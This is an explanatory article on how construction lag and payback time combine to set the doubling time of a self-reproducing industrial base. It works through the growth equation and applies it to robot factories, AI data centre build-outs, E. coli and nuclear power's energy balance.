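# How construction lag and physical payback time limit the doubling of industrial capital

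## What are construction lag and payback time?

Construction lag and payback time both limit how fast industry can grow by reinvesting what it makes. Construction lag is the time between committing goods to a new plant and getting output from it. Payback time is how long a working plant takes to produce as many goods as building it used up. The two are easy to confuse, but they affect growth very differently. Both matter to a question that economists and AI researchers have recently taken up, which is how quickly the stock of machines would grow if machines could do all the work of making machines.

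Suppose plant A takes one month to build, and its output takes three years to replace the machines and materials that went into it. Plant B takes three years to build, but its output replaces the machines and materials that went into it in one month. If the owners of each kind put all their output into more plants of the same kind, and all the goods for a new plant go in on the first day of construction, industry A doubles about every 2.1 years and industry B about every 9.5 months, even though plant B takes 36 times as long to build.

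| | Construction lag (L) | Payback time (P) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1 month | 3 years | 0.32 per year | 2.1 years |
| Plant B | 3 years | 1 month | 0.87 per year | 9.5 months |

Industry B grows faster because each working plant produces enough every month to build another, and its owner starts the second new plant before the first one opens. Once industry B is growing steadily, it has nearly thirteen plants under construction for every one in operation. Industry A has fewer than three under construction for every hundred in operation. The goods tied up in unfinished plants are called work in progress.

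### Capital, growth and doubling

Capital here means durable productive goods such as machines, buildings, power plants and robots, not money. A self-reproducing industrial base is a set of plants and machines that together can make everything needed to build another such set, without human labour.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, says that a single robot probably could not build another robot, but a large array of machines in many factories, each making parts for the others, might. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, an online essay about a small automatic factory, repeats an old observation that a machine shop can make any part of itself "given steel, a machinist and enough time", but the shop cannot supply the steel or the machinist. A complete set would also need steelworks, mines, power stations and something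 to replace the machinist. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for much the same thing, meaning AI systems with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that need no human labour to keep growing.

The reinvested share, s, is the fraction of net output used to build new capital instead of being consumed. Net output is what remains after running needs and upkeep. Plants A and B have s = 1. If their owners consumed half of the net output, each plant would take twice as long to produce enough to build another.

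When the reinvested share and the production methods stay the same, each year's new capital is proportional to the capital that made it, so growth is exponential. A stock that starts at K₀ reaches K₀ × e^(gt) after t years, where g is the continuous growth rate per year and e is about 2.718. The stock doubles when e^(gT) = 2, where T is the doubling time. Then gT equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so T = 0.693 / g. For industry B, g is 0.87 per year, so T is about 0.79 years, or 9.5 months.

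Capital grows by more than g over a year because the new capital starts contributing before the year is out. Industry B, with g = 0.87, grows by about 140% in twelve months, while an industry with g = 0.693 grows by 100%. The values of g in the table solve the equation gP = e^(−gL), where P is the payback time and L is the construction lag.

### Why the question depends on automating labour

None of this describes industry today, because factories need human workers. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that building many more factories now would be useless because there would be no workers to staff them or to use the extra machines they produced. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out capital.

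*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets out growth theory's standard account of what limits growth. Capital accumulates as output rises but labour does not, so labour becomes relatively scarce and limits output. Sustained growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by roughly 2% a year in the developed world.

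*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's largest, with some 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. One industry can hire that many people, but if every industry tried to double at once, there would be nobody left to hire. Even a plant that could produce output worth its own cost in a month would then stand empty for lack of workers.

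Labour that factories can produce removes this limit. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as doing a worker's tasks but accumulating through investment, as capital does. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines substitute perfectly for people, and output is a constant times capital plus another constant times labour. The constant on capital is then "how many machines a machine can build per year". In this model, capital grows exponentially without new workers or new inventions.

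Ignoring wear, that constant is the inverse of payback time. For example, a machine that builds half a machine a year has a payback time of two years. The model has no construction lag, because output becomes working capital immediately.

The machines that replace workers need not make up much of industrial output either. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a more technical series, Binder calculates the mix of industries that would grow fastest with current American production methods. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in that mix and data centres 0.5%.

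For machines to multiply quickly, only the making of capital goods has to do without people. Trammell and Korinek point out that consumer services could still depend on human workers, and Binder likewise considers it irrelevant whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people from the other nineteen tasks can move into the twentieth. Even then, an economy that doubled every year would grow twenty-fold and reach this limit in a little over four years. Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by then, but this forecast about technology could be wrong.

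### The exact definitions

Construction lag, L, is the average time between committing goods to a new plant and the plant's first useful output. Goods are committed once they go to the plant and can't be used for anything else. The lag is an average because goods are committed at different times. If a factory takes six months to build, the goods in its foundations are committed six months before it starts producing, and the last machines just before, so Binder puts the effective lag at about three months. (Plants A and B need no averaging because all their goods go in on the first day.) The lag includes any time engineers spend commissioning the plant after the building is finished.

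Payback time, P, is how long a working plant takes to produce enough goods, beyond those used for its own operation and upkeep, to build an equal plant. Suppose building a plant uses up 24 truckloads of goods, and the plant produces 10 truckloads a year, of which 2 go to running and repairing it. The remaining 8 are available for a new plant, so P is 24 / 8, or three years, as for plant A.

Real plants make one or two products and need thousands, so P strictly applies only to a whole industrial base. Binder also defines a payback time for a single sector in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, as the time the sector's capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including what suppliers use along the way. Energy is the easiest case. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

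The payback time P starts when the construction lag L ends, so a short payback time is not evidence of a short lag. The panel's payback time is ten days whether its makers spent the 100 megajoules the day before it was switched on or a year before. Binder makes the same point about energy payback, which compares total energy in with total energy out regardless of when the energy was committed.

### Four quantities that are neither

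**Financial payback.** A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder uses this example effectively to show that investors would want such robots, but it does not show that the number of robots could double in six weeks. A robot that sweeps floors for six weeks saves wages but makes none of the motors or gearboxes needed for another robot. The $30 wage also depends on labour being scarce. It would presumably fall as robots multiplied, while each robot would still need the same amount of steel and copper. Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy.

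Edhan and Hellman's model separates money from goods even more sharply. They ask when the owners of machines and artificial labour would save enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. In their model, a step in automation can bring that point closer by shifting income towards artificial labour, even if it lowers total output and so leaves fewer goods to build with.

**Order-to-delivery time.** Large power transformers take about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for one. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder counts the three months and leaves out the queue. This follows from the definition of L, since nobody has yet set aside copper for a transformer that is only on order. The queue would count if the rest of a power station stood finished and idle until the transformer arrived, because those goods would be waiting. Leaving out queues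 also makes most sense for an economy in which transformer factories already grow in step with everything else. An expansion that started from today's industry would run into the queue first.

Service life affects the payback time P only through upkeep, because the sooner things wear out, the more output goes to replacing them. Today's large solar installations take about a year to pay back the energy that went into them and then last about twenty-five years. A panel that needed a year to repay its energy but failed after nine months could never replace itself. Beyond that, durability adds little in a fast-growing economy. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billion-fold in thirty years, so a machine that lasts that long is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its working life.

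**The time one machine spends making one product** does not measure how fast machines can reproduce. Denain and Rivière report that RoboFab, a factory for humanoid robots, has a target of 10,000 robots a year, which is one every 53 minutes if it never stops. That figure leaves out the building of the factory. To find P, one would have to know the quantity of goods used up in building the factory and its suppliers, and to find L, how long those goods waited before the first robot came out.

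### "Time to make a copy of itself"

People who write about self-reproducing machines often give a single number for the time a machine or factory takes to copy itself. This can mean either the time it takes to construct the copy, which is close to L, or the time it takes to produce what the copy requires, which is P. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* uses the second meaning, defining energy payback time as the time a panel takes to gather enough energy to produce another copy.

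Both invented plants "copy themselves in one month" on one of these readings and in three years on the other. Adding the two times together does not show which industry doubles faster. Plants A and B both take 37 months from the first goods committed to the day the plant has produced enough to build a successor, yet industry B doubles more than two and a half times as fast as industry A.

In a third use, the copying time is the doubling time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) plot "replication time" against mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial systems, including a lunar factory that NASA once proposed, with a replication time of one year. They suggest months to a year for a typical machine shop or industrial park, and estimate that expanding a stock a millionfold takes about twenty replication cycles, because each cycle doubles it.

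For bacteria, the time to make a copy is the same as the time to double, because a cell puts its growth into one successor at a time and both cells start again when it divides. The two times can differ for factories, which can contribute to several new plants at once and start one before the last has opened. If capital doubled in each one-month cycle, it would expand a millionfold in twenty months, whereas industry B would need about 16 years and industry A about 43.

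## How do the two combine into one doubling time?

The growth rates of plants A and B solve the equation gP = e^(−gL). The derivation follows the goods from the plants that make them to the plants built from them.

### The growth equation

Let K(t) be the capital in operation at time t, measured in plants. Each plant produces enough goods to build one new plant every P years, so K(t) plants produce enough for K(t)/P new plants a year. If P is half a year, for example, 100 plants produce enough for 200 new ones a year. Suppose the owners commit all these goods to building new plants as soon as they have them.

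Goods committed today start producing L years from now. The plants that open today therefore consist of goods committed L years ago, when only K(t − L) plants were working. So working capital grows at the rate

dK/dt = K(t − L) / P.

Now suppose that the industry grows steadily, with K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt). The left side becomes g × K₀ × e^(gt), and the right side becomes K₀ × e^(g(t − L)) / P. Dividing both by K₀ × e^(gt) gives g = e^(−gL) / P, or

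gP × e^(gL) = 1.

Without a lag, the growth rate g would be 1/P, where P is the payback time. A lag of L years multiplies this by e^(−gL), which is the size of the industry L years ago as a fraction of its size today. The faster the industry grows, the smaller that fraction is, so a given lag reduces the growth rate proportionally more in a fast-growing industry than in a slow one.

The derivation assumes that twice as many plants make twice as much, and that P and L stay the same as the industry expands. It also assumes that builders commit all the goods for a plant at once, although they usually spread their spending over the construction period. Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016) find in *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* that the pattern of spending also affects growth.

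The equation has g both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it, but trial and error works well. Take P = 1 year and L = 1 year, which leaves g × e^g = 1:

- g = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 1.649 = 0.82, which is too low.
- g = 0.6 gives 0.6 × 1.822 = 1.09, which is too high.
- g = 0.57 gives 0.57 × 1.768 = 1.008, which is slightly too high.
- g = 0.567 gives 0.567 × 1.763 = 1.000.

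The doubling time is then 0.693 / 0.567, or 1.22 years.

There is also a general formula. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by L/P gives gL × e^(gL) = L/P. Mathematicians have a name for the function that solves equations of this kind, the Lambert function, W. For a positive number x, W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by e raised to that same number. For example, W(10) is about 1.746, because 1.746 × e^1.746 is about 10. So gL = W(L/P), and

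g = W(L/P) / L and T = 0.693 × L / W(L/P).

### Why a lag slows growth

The construction lag slows growth by tying up capital in plants that aren't producing anything yet, though it doesn't reduce the output of a working plant. On the steady path, the goods in unfinished plants amount to e^(gL) − 1 times the working capital. With P and L both one year, that is 0.76, so for every 100 working plants there are 76 under construction. The 100 working plants produce the goods for 100 new plants a year, but the whole stock, including unfinished plants, is 176. It therefore grows at 100/176, or 0.57 per year, the same rate as before.

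Since e^(gT) = 2, the factor e^(gL) is the same as 2^(L/T), and the growth equation can also take the form

T = 0.693 × P × 2^(L/T).

The doubling time equals the doubling time without a construction lag, multiplied by the factor by which the industry grows during one lag.

### Where the equation comes from

Economists usually call L the gestation lag or the time to build. In *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to an 1871 discussion by William Stanley Jevons and credit Kalecki's *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935) with first linking it to fluctuations in the whole economy.

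Tinbergen describes Kalecki's model in a survey of business-cycle theories in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Firms order investment goods, which arrive after a fixed period, and activity in the investment-goods industries is proportional to the stock of unfilled orders. Firms order more when profits are high relative to the capital they already have. Because the new capital arrives late, orders overshoot and then fall back, and with realistic numbers the model produces a cycle of about ten years. Tinbergen notes that there would be no cycle without the lag. The growth equation uses the same lag with a much simpler investment rule, in which owners reinvest everything.

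Prescott and Kydland also studied fluctuations in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). They took a standard growth model, assumed that new productive capital takes more than one period to build, and fitted the model to quarterly American data from after the Second World War. Their productive capital, like K here, excludes half-finished ships and factories. Hartley, Hoover and Salyer trace the real business cycle school, which explains booms and recessions largely by changes in technology, to the paper's opening remark that "wine is not made in a day".

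Growth theorists then added the lag to the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. This model suits an industry that needs no workers. Bambi's *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build* (2008) proved that the AK model with a lag has exactly one steady growth path. Fabbri and colleagues obtain the growth equation in other symbols and interpret its solution as the "maximal attainable growth rate", which an economy reaches only if it consumes nothing. *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model* (Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi, 2009) refers to a "maximum capital reproduction rate". The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives the same equation from a one-sector model to explain why lags matter more in a faster-growing economy.

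Bambi also proved that the economy approaches its steady path in waves. If a storm stops all construction starts for a month, no plants will open during the corresponding month one lag later. The industry will then have fewer plants to make goods, so openings will dip again, by less, after another lag. The growth equation shows how quickly such waves fade when owners reinvest everything. With P and L both one year, the waves shrink each year to about an eighth of their size relative to the trend. With P = 0.1 years and L = 2 years, they still have about 43% of their relative size after two years. A doubling time calculated from the equation is therefore less reliable as a short-run forecast when the lag is many times the payback time.

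### Doubling times for different lags

| Construction lag (L) | Doubling time (T) if P = 1 year | Doubling time (T) if P = 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 years | 0.07 years |
| 0.5 years | 0.99 years | 0.26 years |
| 1 year | 1.22 years | 0.40 years |
| 2 years | 1.63 years | 0.63 years |
| 4 years | 2.31 years | 1.03 years |

A six-month construction lag lengthens the doubling time by about 40% if the payback time is one year, but nearly quadruples it if the payback time is a tenth of a year. Cutting the payback time from one year to a tenth of a year shortens the doubling time by a factor of ten if there is no lag, but by a factor of only a little more than two if the lag is four years.

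When the lag L is much smaller than the payback time P, the industry hardly grows during one lag, and e^(gL) is close to 1 + gL. The two times can then be added, giving a growth rate of about 1/(P + L) and a doubling time T of about 0.693 × (P + L). If the lag is short enough to ignore, T is 0.693P.

*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013), a paper on how quickly new technologies replace old ones, reaches the same sum from a different starting point. Mercure treats machines as a population with births and deaths, in which an industry uses part of its sales income to expand its production capacity. Apart from wear, the resulting equation has the same form as the growth equation. Mercure suggests that the lag hardly matters for vehicles, because they are ready to use when they leave the factory, but that it may be several years for power plants and wind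 turbines.

The sum is always an upper limit on the doubling time, but it becomes less accurate as the lag gets longer. With P = 0.1 years and L = 2 years, it gives 1.46 years, more than twice the true figure of 0.63.

**Long lags.** When L is much larger than P, it helps to take logarithms of gL × e^(gL) = L/P, which gives

gL = ln(L/P) − ln(gL).

The payback time P now appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large change in P has a modest effect. With a lag of one year, cutting P from a year to a tenth of a year shortens the doubling time from 1.22 years to 0.40. Cutting P to a hundredth of a year shortens it to 0.20 years, and a thousandth, or about nine hours, only to 0.13. Changes in the lag L have a much larger effect. With P at a tenth of a year, doubling the lag from two years to four lengthens the doubling time by 64%.

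Mercure concludes that when the lag is very long, an industry grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72, in the time it takes to build a plant. This is wrong because Mercure's approximation assumes that gL is close to 1, which is true only when L is around 2.72P. When L is 20P, the industry grows ninefold during one lag.

Mercure's equation also applies only when customers will buy everything the industry can make. Otherwise demand limits growth, regardless of P and L. A self-reproducing industrial base avoids this problem as long as its owners reinvest, because they buy its output themselves.

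### When does the doubling time equal the payback time?

If a plant can produce its own replacement in a year, the industry's doubling time still depends on the construction lag. With no lag, the industry would double in 0.69 years, because goods made in January would already be making more goods in February. If the lag were long, doubling would take more than a year. Setting the doubling time T equal to the payback time P in the formula T = 0.693 × P × 2^(L/T) gives 2^(L/P) = 1.443, so the two times are equal only when the lag L is about 0.53P.

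An example shows why the answer is close to a half. If an owner stores a plant's output for a year and turns all of it into a second plant on the last day, the industry doubles every year. The first goods wait a year before they produce anything and the last wait hardly any time, so the average lag is about six months.

Models that advance in yearly steps contain the same lag, even if unintentionally, because what the economy makes in one year starts work in the next. If P is one year, capital in such a model doubles every year. Bambi and Gori (2012), in *Unifying time-to-build theory*, point out that economists usually convert these models to continuous time by shrinking the step to zero, which shrinks the lag to zero too. The doubling time in the example then falls from a year to 0.69 years, even though construction is no faster. Bambi and Gori instead keep the lag fixed in calendar time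 as the steps shrink. They illustrate this with an example from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk of a ship, which cannot be built in a day however often people make decisions.

### How much does a small improvement help?

Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives ln g + ln P + gL = 0. If P and L change by small percentages, g has to change so that the sum stays at zero. It follows that

- a 1% cut in P shortens the doubling time by 1/(1 + gL) per cent, and
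- a 1% cut in L shortens it by gL/(1 + gL) per cent.

If the construction lag and the payback time both shrink by 1%, everything happens 1% faster, so the doubling time also shrinks by 1%. The separate effects of the two changes therefore always add up to 1%.

| L divided by P | T divided by P | Effect on T of a 1% cut in P | Effect on T of a 1% cut in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | −0.92% | −0.08% |
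| 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.73% | −0.27% |
| 1 | 1.22 | −0.64% | −0.36% |
| 2.72 | 1.88 | −0.50% | −0.50% |
| 10 | 3.97 | −0.36% | −0.64% |
| 100 | 20.5 | −0.23% | −0.77% |

The construction lag L and the payback time P have equal effects when gL = 1. Since gL × e^(gL) = L/P, this happens when L/P = e, or when the lag is about 2.72 times the payback time. When the lag is 100 times the payback time, P still accounts for nearly a quarter of the combined effect.

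The comparison comes out differently in days than in percentages. Taking a day off the payback time always shortens the doubling time more than taking a day off the lag, by a factor of e^(gL). With P = 0.1 years and L = 1 year, the factor is 5.7. The results differ because a day is nearly 3% of that payback time but less than 0.3% of that lag. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each day would be to save.

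### Consumption and wear

If owners reinvest only a share s of net output, they commit sK/P instead of K/P, so P/s replaces P throughout. Consumption therefore lengthens the effective payback time but not the lag, and its proportional effect on the doubling time is smaller when the lag is long relative to P. With no lag, consuming half of net output makes the doubling time twice as long. With P and L both one year, it raises the doubling time by about 60%, from 1.22 years to 1.97. With P = 0.1 years and L = 1 year, the increase is about 30%, from 0.40 years to 0.52.

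Wear has not appeared in the equation so far because P counts only what is left after upkeep. This is a good approximation if repairs take effect at once, as when a mechanic fits a spare bearing overnight. But some replacements take as long as new construction. To allow for this, let d be the fraction of working capital that wears out each year, count P before any deduction for wear, and let s be the share of this larger output that goes to replacements and new plants together. Working capital then grows at the rate

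dK/dt = sK(t − L)/P − dK(t),

and on a steady path

(g + d) × e^(gL) = s/P.

Bambi and Gori's equation for capital implies this when output is proportional to capital. Mercure's version has e^((g + d)L) in place of e^(gL) because Mercure counts wear from the day of investment, even while the plant is under construction. That assumption might suit steel rusting on a building site, but most wear on machines comes from use.

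To see how much the choice matters, suppose that P before wear is one year, L is one year, a tenth of capital wears out each year, and owners reinvest everything:

| Treatment of wear | Doubling time (T) |
|---|---|
| No wear | 1.22 years |
| Repairs take effect at once | 1.31 years |
| Replacements take as long as new plants | 1.38 years |
| Goods also wear out during construction | 1.48 years |

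The three ways of treating wear give doubling times that differ by about two months. If only 3% of capital wore out each year, they would differ by about sixteen days.

In the equation (g + d) × e^(gL) = s/P, growth stops when s/P falls to d, because the plants then produce only enough to replace what wears out. As long as s/P is greater than d, the industry grows, however long its plants take to build.

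## Can an industry double faster than one plant can be built?

An industry can double several times while a single plant is under construction if the payback time is short enough. Setting the doubling time T equal to the construction lag L in the formula T = 0.693 × P × 2^(L/T) gives L = 1.386P, so the industry doubles in one lag when the payback time P is about 0.72L. Any shorter payback time makes the doubling time shorter than the lag. If a plant takes three years to build, for example, the industry doubles in less than three years when a working plant can produce the goods needed to build another in less than about two years and two months.

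This works because owners can start new plants before earlier ones are finished, as the owners of industry B do.

### How much has to be under construction at once?

If all the goods for a plant go in on the first day of construction, an industry with growth rate g, doubling time T and construction lag L has e^(gL) − 1, or equivalently 2^(L/T) − 1, unfinished plants for every working one, because every plant that will open during the next period of length L is already under construction.

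| Doublings in one lag (L/T) | Payback time this requires | Plants under construction per working plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04L | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.72L | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18L | 3 |
| 3 | 0.06L | 7 |
| 4 | 0.02L | 15 |

To double every year, an industry with a three-year construction lag needs a payback time of about 66 days. For every 100 working plants, it has 700 under construction, and over the next twelve months it will open 100 plants and start 800. Seven-eighths of the steel and concrete in its plants is in plants that aren't producing yet.

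If each site keeps a crane for the full three years, the industry also needs 700 cranes, and twice as many a year later. Someone has to make those cranes, so they count among the goods that each new plant requires. A crane that spends three years at each site serves a twelfth as many sites as one that spends three months, so slow construction can lengthen the payback time as well as the lag.

Fewer goods are tied up if builders use them gradually. Suppose construction takes C years and uses goods at a steady rate. Each site then uses one plant's worth of goods every C years, while each working plant produces one plant's worth every P years, so a working plant can supply C/P sites. The number of sites per working plant is also 2^(C/T) − 1, by the same reasoning as before. Therefore

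2^(C/T) = 1 + C/P.

The doubling time T equals the construction time C when the payback time P also equals C. If a plant takes two years to build and two years to pay back, the industry doubles every two years. With a shorter payback time, it doubles before builders can finish one plant. The condition P < C is easier to meet than P < 0.72L because the average item waits only about half the construction time.

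### Overlapping copies in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* overlaps its work in the same way. It can divide about every 20 minutes, although it needs about 40 minutes to copy its chromosome and then roughly another 20 to divide. Cooper and Helmstetter explained in 1968 that a fast-growing cell starts a new round of copying before the last one ends. The time between divisions therefore "is not limited by the time required to replicate" the chromosome, as *DNA double-strand break repair in Escherichia coli perturbs cell division* puts it.

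The chromosome copying needed for a given division starts an hour earlier, when the cell's grandmother is born. The cells double three times in that hour, so the average cell carries eight (2³) copies of the point on the chromosome where copying starts. A cell that divides once an hour carries two on average.

### When the lag does limit growth

An industry with nothing under construction can't open a new plant until one full construction lag has passed. Suppose the owners of 100 plants like plant B, with a one-month payback time and a three-year lag, have nothing under construction and begin to reinvest all their output. They start 1,200 plants a year, but after three years they still have only 100 in operation. They have 1,300 after four years and 3,700 after six. An industry that began with 100 working plants but was already growing steadily would have about 19,000 after six years. The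 industry that began with nothing under construction eventually grows at the same rate, but stays about 18 months behind.

Denain and Rivière call this delay "hard latency" in their study of robot production. They estimate it at six to nine months for a new robot factory in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting an existing American car plant might take six to ten months. In their scenario, demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. Building factories then takes up much of 2028, which leaves about two years of full-speed humanoid robot production by the end of 2030.

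The lag also matters when people need the result of one project before they can start the next. For example, engineers may want to run a pilot plant before they design a larger one. If each step takes L years and multiplies capacity by m, the doubling time is 0.693 × L / ln(m). Steps that double capacity give a doubling time of L. Tenfold steps give 0.30L, so even without overlap an industry can double in less than one lag if it can get enough goods for such large steps.

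### Will longer lead times slow the growth of AI computing?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing capacity. It defined lead time as the time from planning a project to putting it to use. This is about half a year for a laboratory that only needs to buy chips, but four to five years for one that needs a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. It also expected investors, unsure of their returns, to expand in steps and check the results of each before paying for the next.

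OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the value of that hardware was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

A long lead time would not slow this growth by itself. If every data centre took five years to build and companies ordered 2.2 times as much capacity each year, they would also open 2.2 times as much each year. Growth slows while lead times are getting longer, because each larger project opens later than the trend would suggest. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If lead times lengthen by a year over that period, the increase takes 3.9 years and growth falls to about 1.8-fold a year.

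A trillion-dollar cluster would cost about 67 times as much as a $15 billion one, so its lead time would be about 1.8 years longer. If companies kept ordering on the old schedule, it would arrive around 2032. The other three years of delay in Epoch AI's forecast seem to depend on investors waiting for results. If they do wait, longer lead times slow growth substantially. Tenfold steps that take three years each allow growth of about 2.15-fold a year, which is close to the rate Epoch AI reported. If each step takes four and a half years, growth falls to about 1.7-fold a year.

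So far, companies have not waited. In December 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world had computing capacity equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site had none. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to become the largest in January 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Meta therefore began a project that would have 37 times the computing capacity of the largest data centre then operating. The record was on course to double about five times by the time Hyperion took it.

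Companies are also building many sites at once. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centres of a gigawatt or more, each run by a different company, were due to come online in 2026. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) found that OpenAI and its partners had 0.3 gigawatts operating in Texas and six more American sites under construction, with plans for over 9 gigawatts by 2029. If Stargate reaches 9 gigawatts at the end of 2029, its capacity will have doubled about every nine months.

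Epoch AI anticipated some of this, noting that developers build very large data centres in phases and that investors might find ways to judge returns before a project is finished. It also mentioned Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that took far less time than usual to build. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company was told the project would take 24 months, finished it in 122 days and then doubled its size in another 92.

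Growth had not clearly slowed by late 2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that total capacity had grown at about the same rate since 2022. Some of this growth comes from better chips, so electrical power is a closer measure of physical plant. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's power capacity at ten months, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. If growth had slowed to 1.8-fold a year, the doubling time would be 14 months.

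The records expected after mid-2026 give Epoch AI's argument some support. In its June list, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, and no site to beat that until October 2027. From July 2026 to January 2028, the record for computing capacity would double about every ten months instead of every seven. The list covers only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but according to *Largest AI Data Center* it probably includes the largest sites up to 2028. Companies could still add chips to existing sites before then.

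### Growth fed from outside

Data centres take longer to build than the industry takes to double. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, reports that they take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less.

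These dates are approximate, because Epoch AI takes the start of construction from satellite images and permits, and usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The average construction lag L is also shorter than the time on site, because builders install the chips, usually the largest cost, near the end. The figures therefore show that an industry can double in less time than it takes to build one plant, but they are weaker evidence that it can double in less than L.

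We cannot estimate the payback time P from data centres, because they do not make the concrete, transformers or chips that go into more data centres. The rest of the economy makes these goods, and technology companies and their investors pay for them. If the supply of these goods grows at a steady rate g and the construction lag L stays constant, data centre capacity also grows at rate g, whatever the values of P and L.

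This can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. If that investment doubled every ten months, it would exceed today's entire GDP in a little over five years. Money is already running short in one sense, since in June 2026 the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but they would still need physical equipment such as transformers.

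Robot output can also double in less time than a new factory takes to build, which is usually ten to twelve months even in China. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months. But these robots did not make the steel, motors and gears for the next ones, and Denain and Rivière mostly do not address robots building robots.

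They also doubt that the humanoid trend will last, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Some of the growth may not require new factories. RoboFab, for example, makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a building with a target of 10,000, so its output could double more than four times before it needed another building.

Wartime industries have grown even faster with help from outside. According to Denain and Rivière, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War and synthetic rubber production about 4.7-fold, so each doubled in less than six months. The government made this possible by redirecting steel, workers and whole car factories from the rest of the economy, since tanks cannot be used to produce more tanks.

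### Does a fast nuclear build-up use more energy than it delivers?

Critics of nuclear power raised a version of this problem in the 1970s. A reactor may supply many times the energy that went into it, but if the number of reactors grows fast enough, building the new ones takes more energy than the working ones supply. Price developed the argument in "Dynamic energy analysis and nuclear power", which makes up half of Lovins and Price's *Non-nuclear futures* (1976), a book from the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

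The principle is correct, but people disagreed about the numbers. Slesser (1978), in *Energy Analysis*, recalled that analysts at first had no consistent method of calculation and that "some bad numbers got into circulation". A workshop at Stanford met in 1975 to define net energy but ended without a formula. Chapman's energy analysis of nuclear power stations, published the same year, left out the energy needed to dismantle them.

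Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, revived the argument. Pearce calculated that nuclear capacity would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. In Pearce's model, the reactors deliver no net energy when the growth rate equals one divided by the energy payback time. That rate is 20% a year for a payback time of five years and 10% a year for a payback time of ten years.

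Pearce assumes that new reactors start producing energy the year after energy is used to build them, so the formula has no multi-year construction lag. With a lag of L years, the energy used today goes into the larger number of reactors that will open L years from now. Construction then takes a share gP × e^(gL) of the energy that working reactors produce. When that share reaches 100%, the industry reinvests all its energy and delivers none, which gives the growth equation again.

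With growth of 10.5% a year, or g = 0.0998, the shares are:

| Energy payback time (P) | Share of output used for construction, no lag | Share with an average lag of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 15% | 20% |
| 5 years | 50% | 67% |
| 10 years | 100% | 135% |

The lag strengthens the critics' argument, but the payback time matters much more. The European estimates that Pearce cites range from 1.5 to 12 years for ore containing 0.1% uranium, and some of the American ones are far longer. *Energy Return on Investment*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that the Forsmark plant in Sweden uses 3.8% of the energy it produces over its lifetime. If the plant runs for forty years, that is about a year and a half of output.

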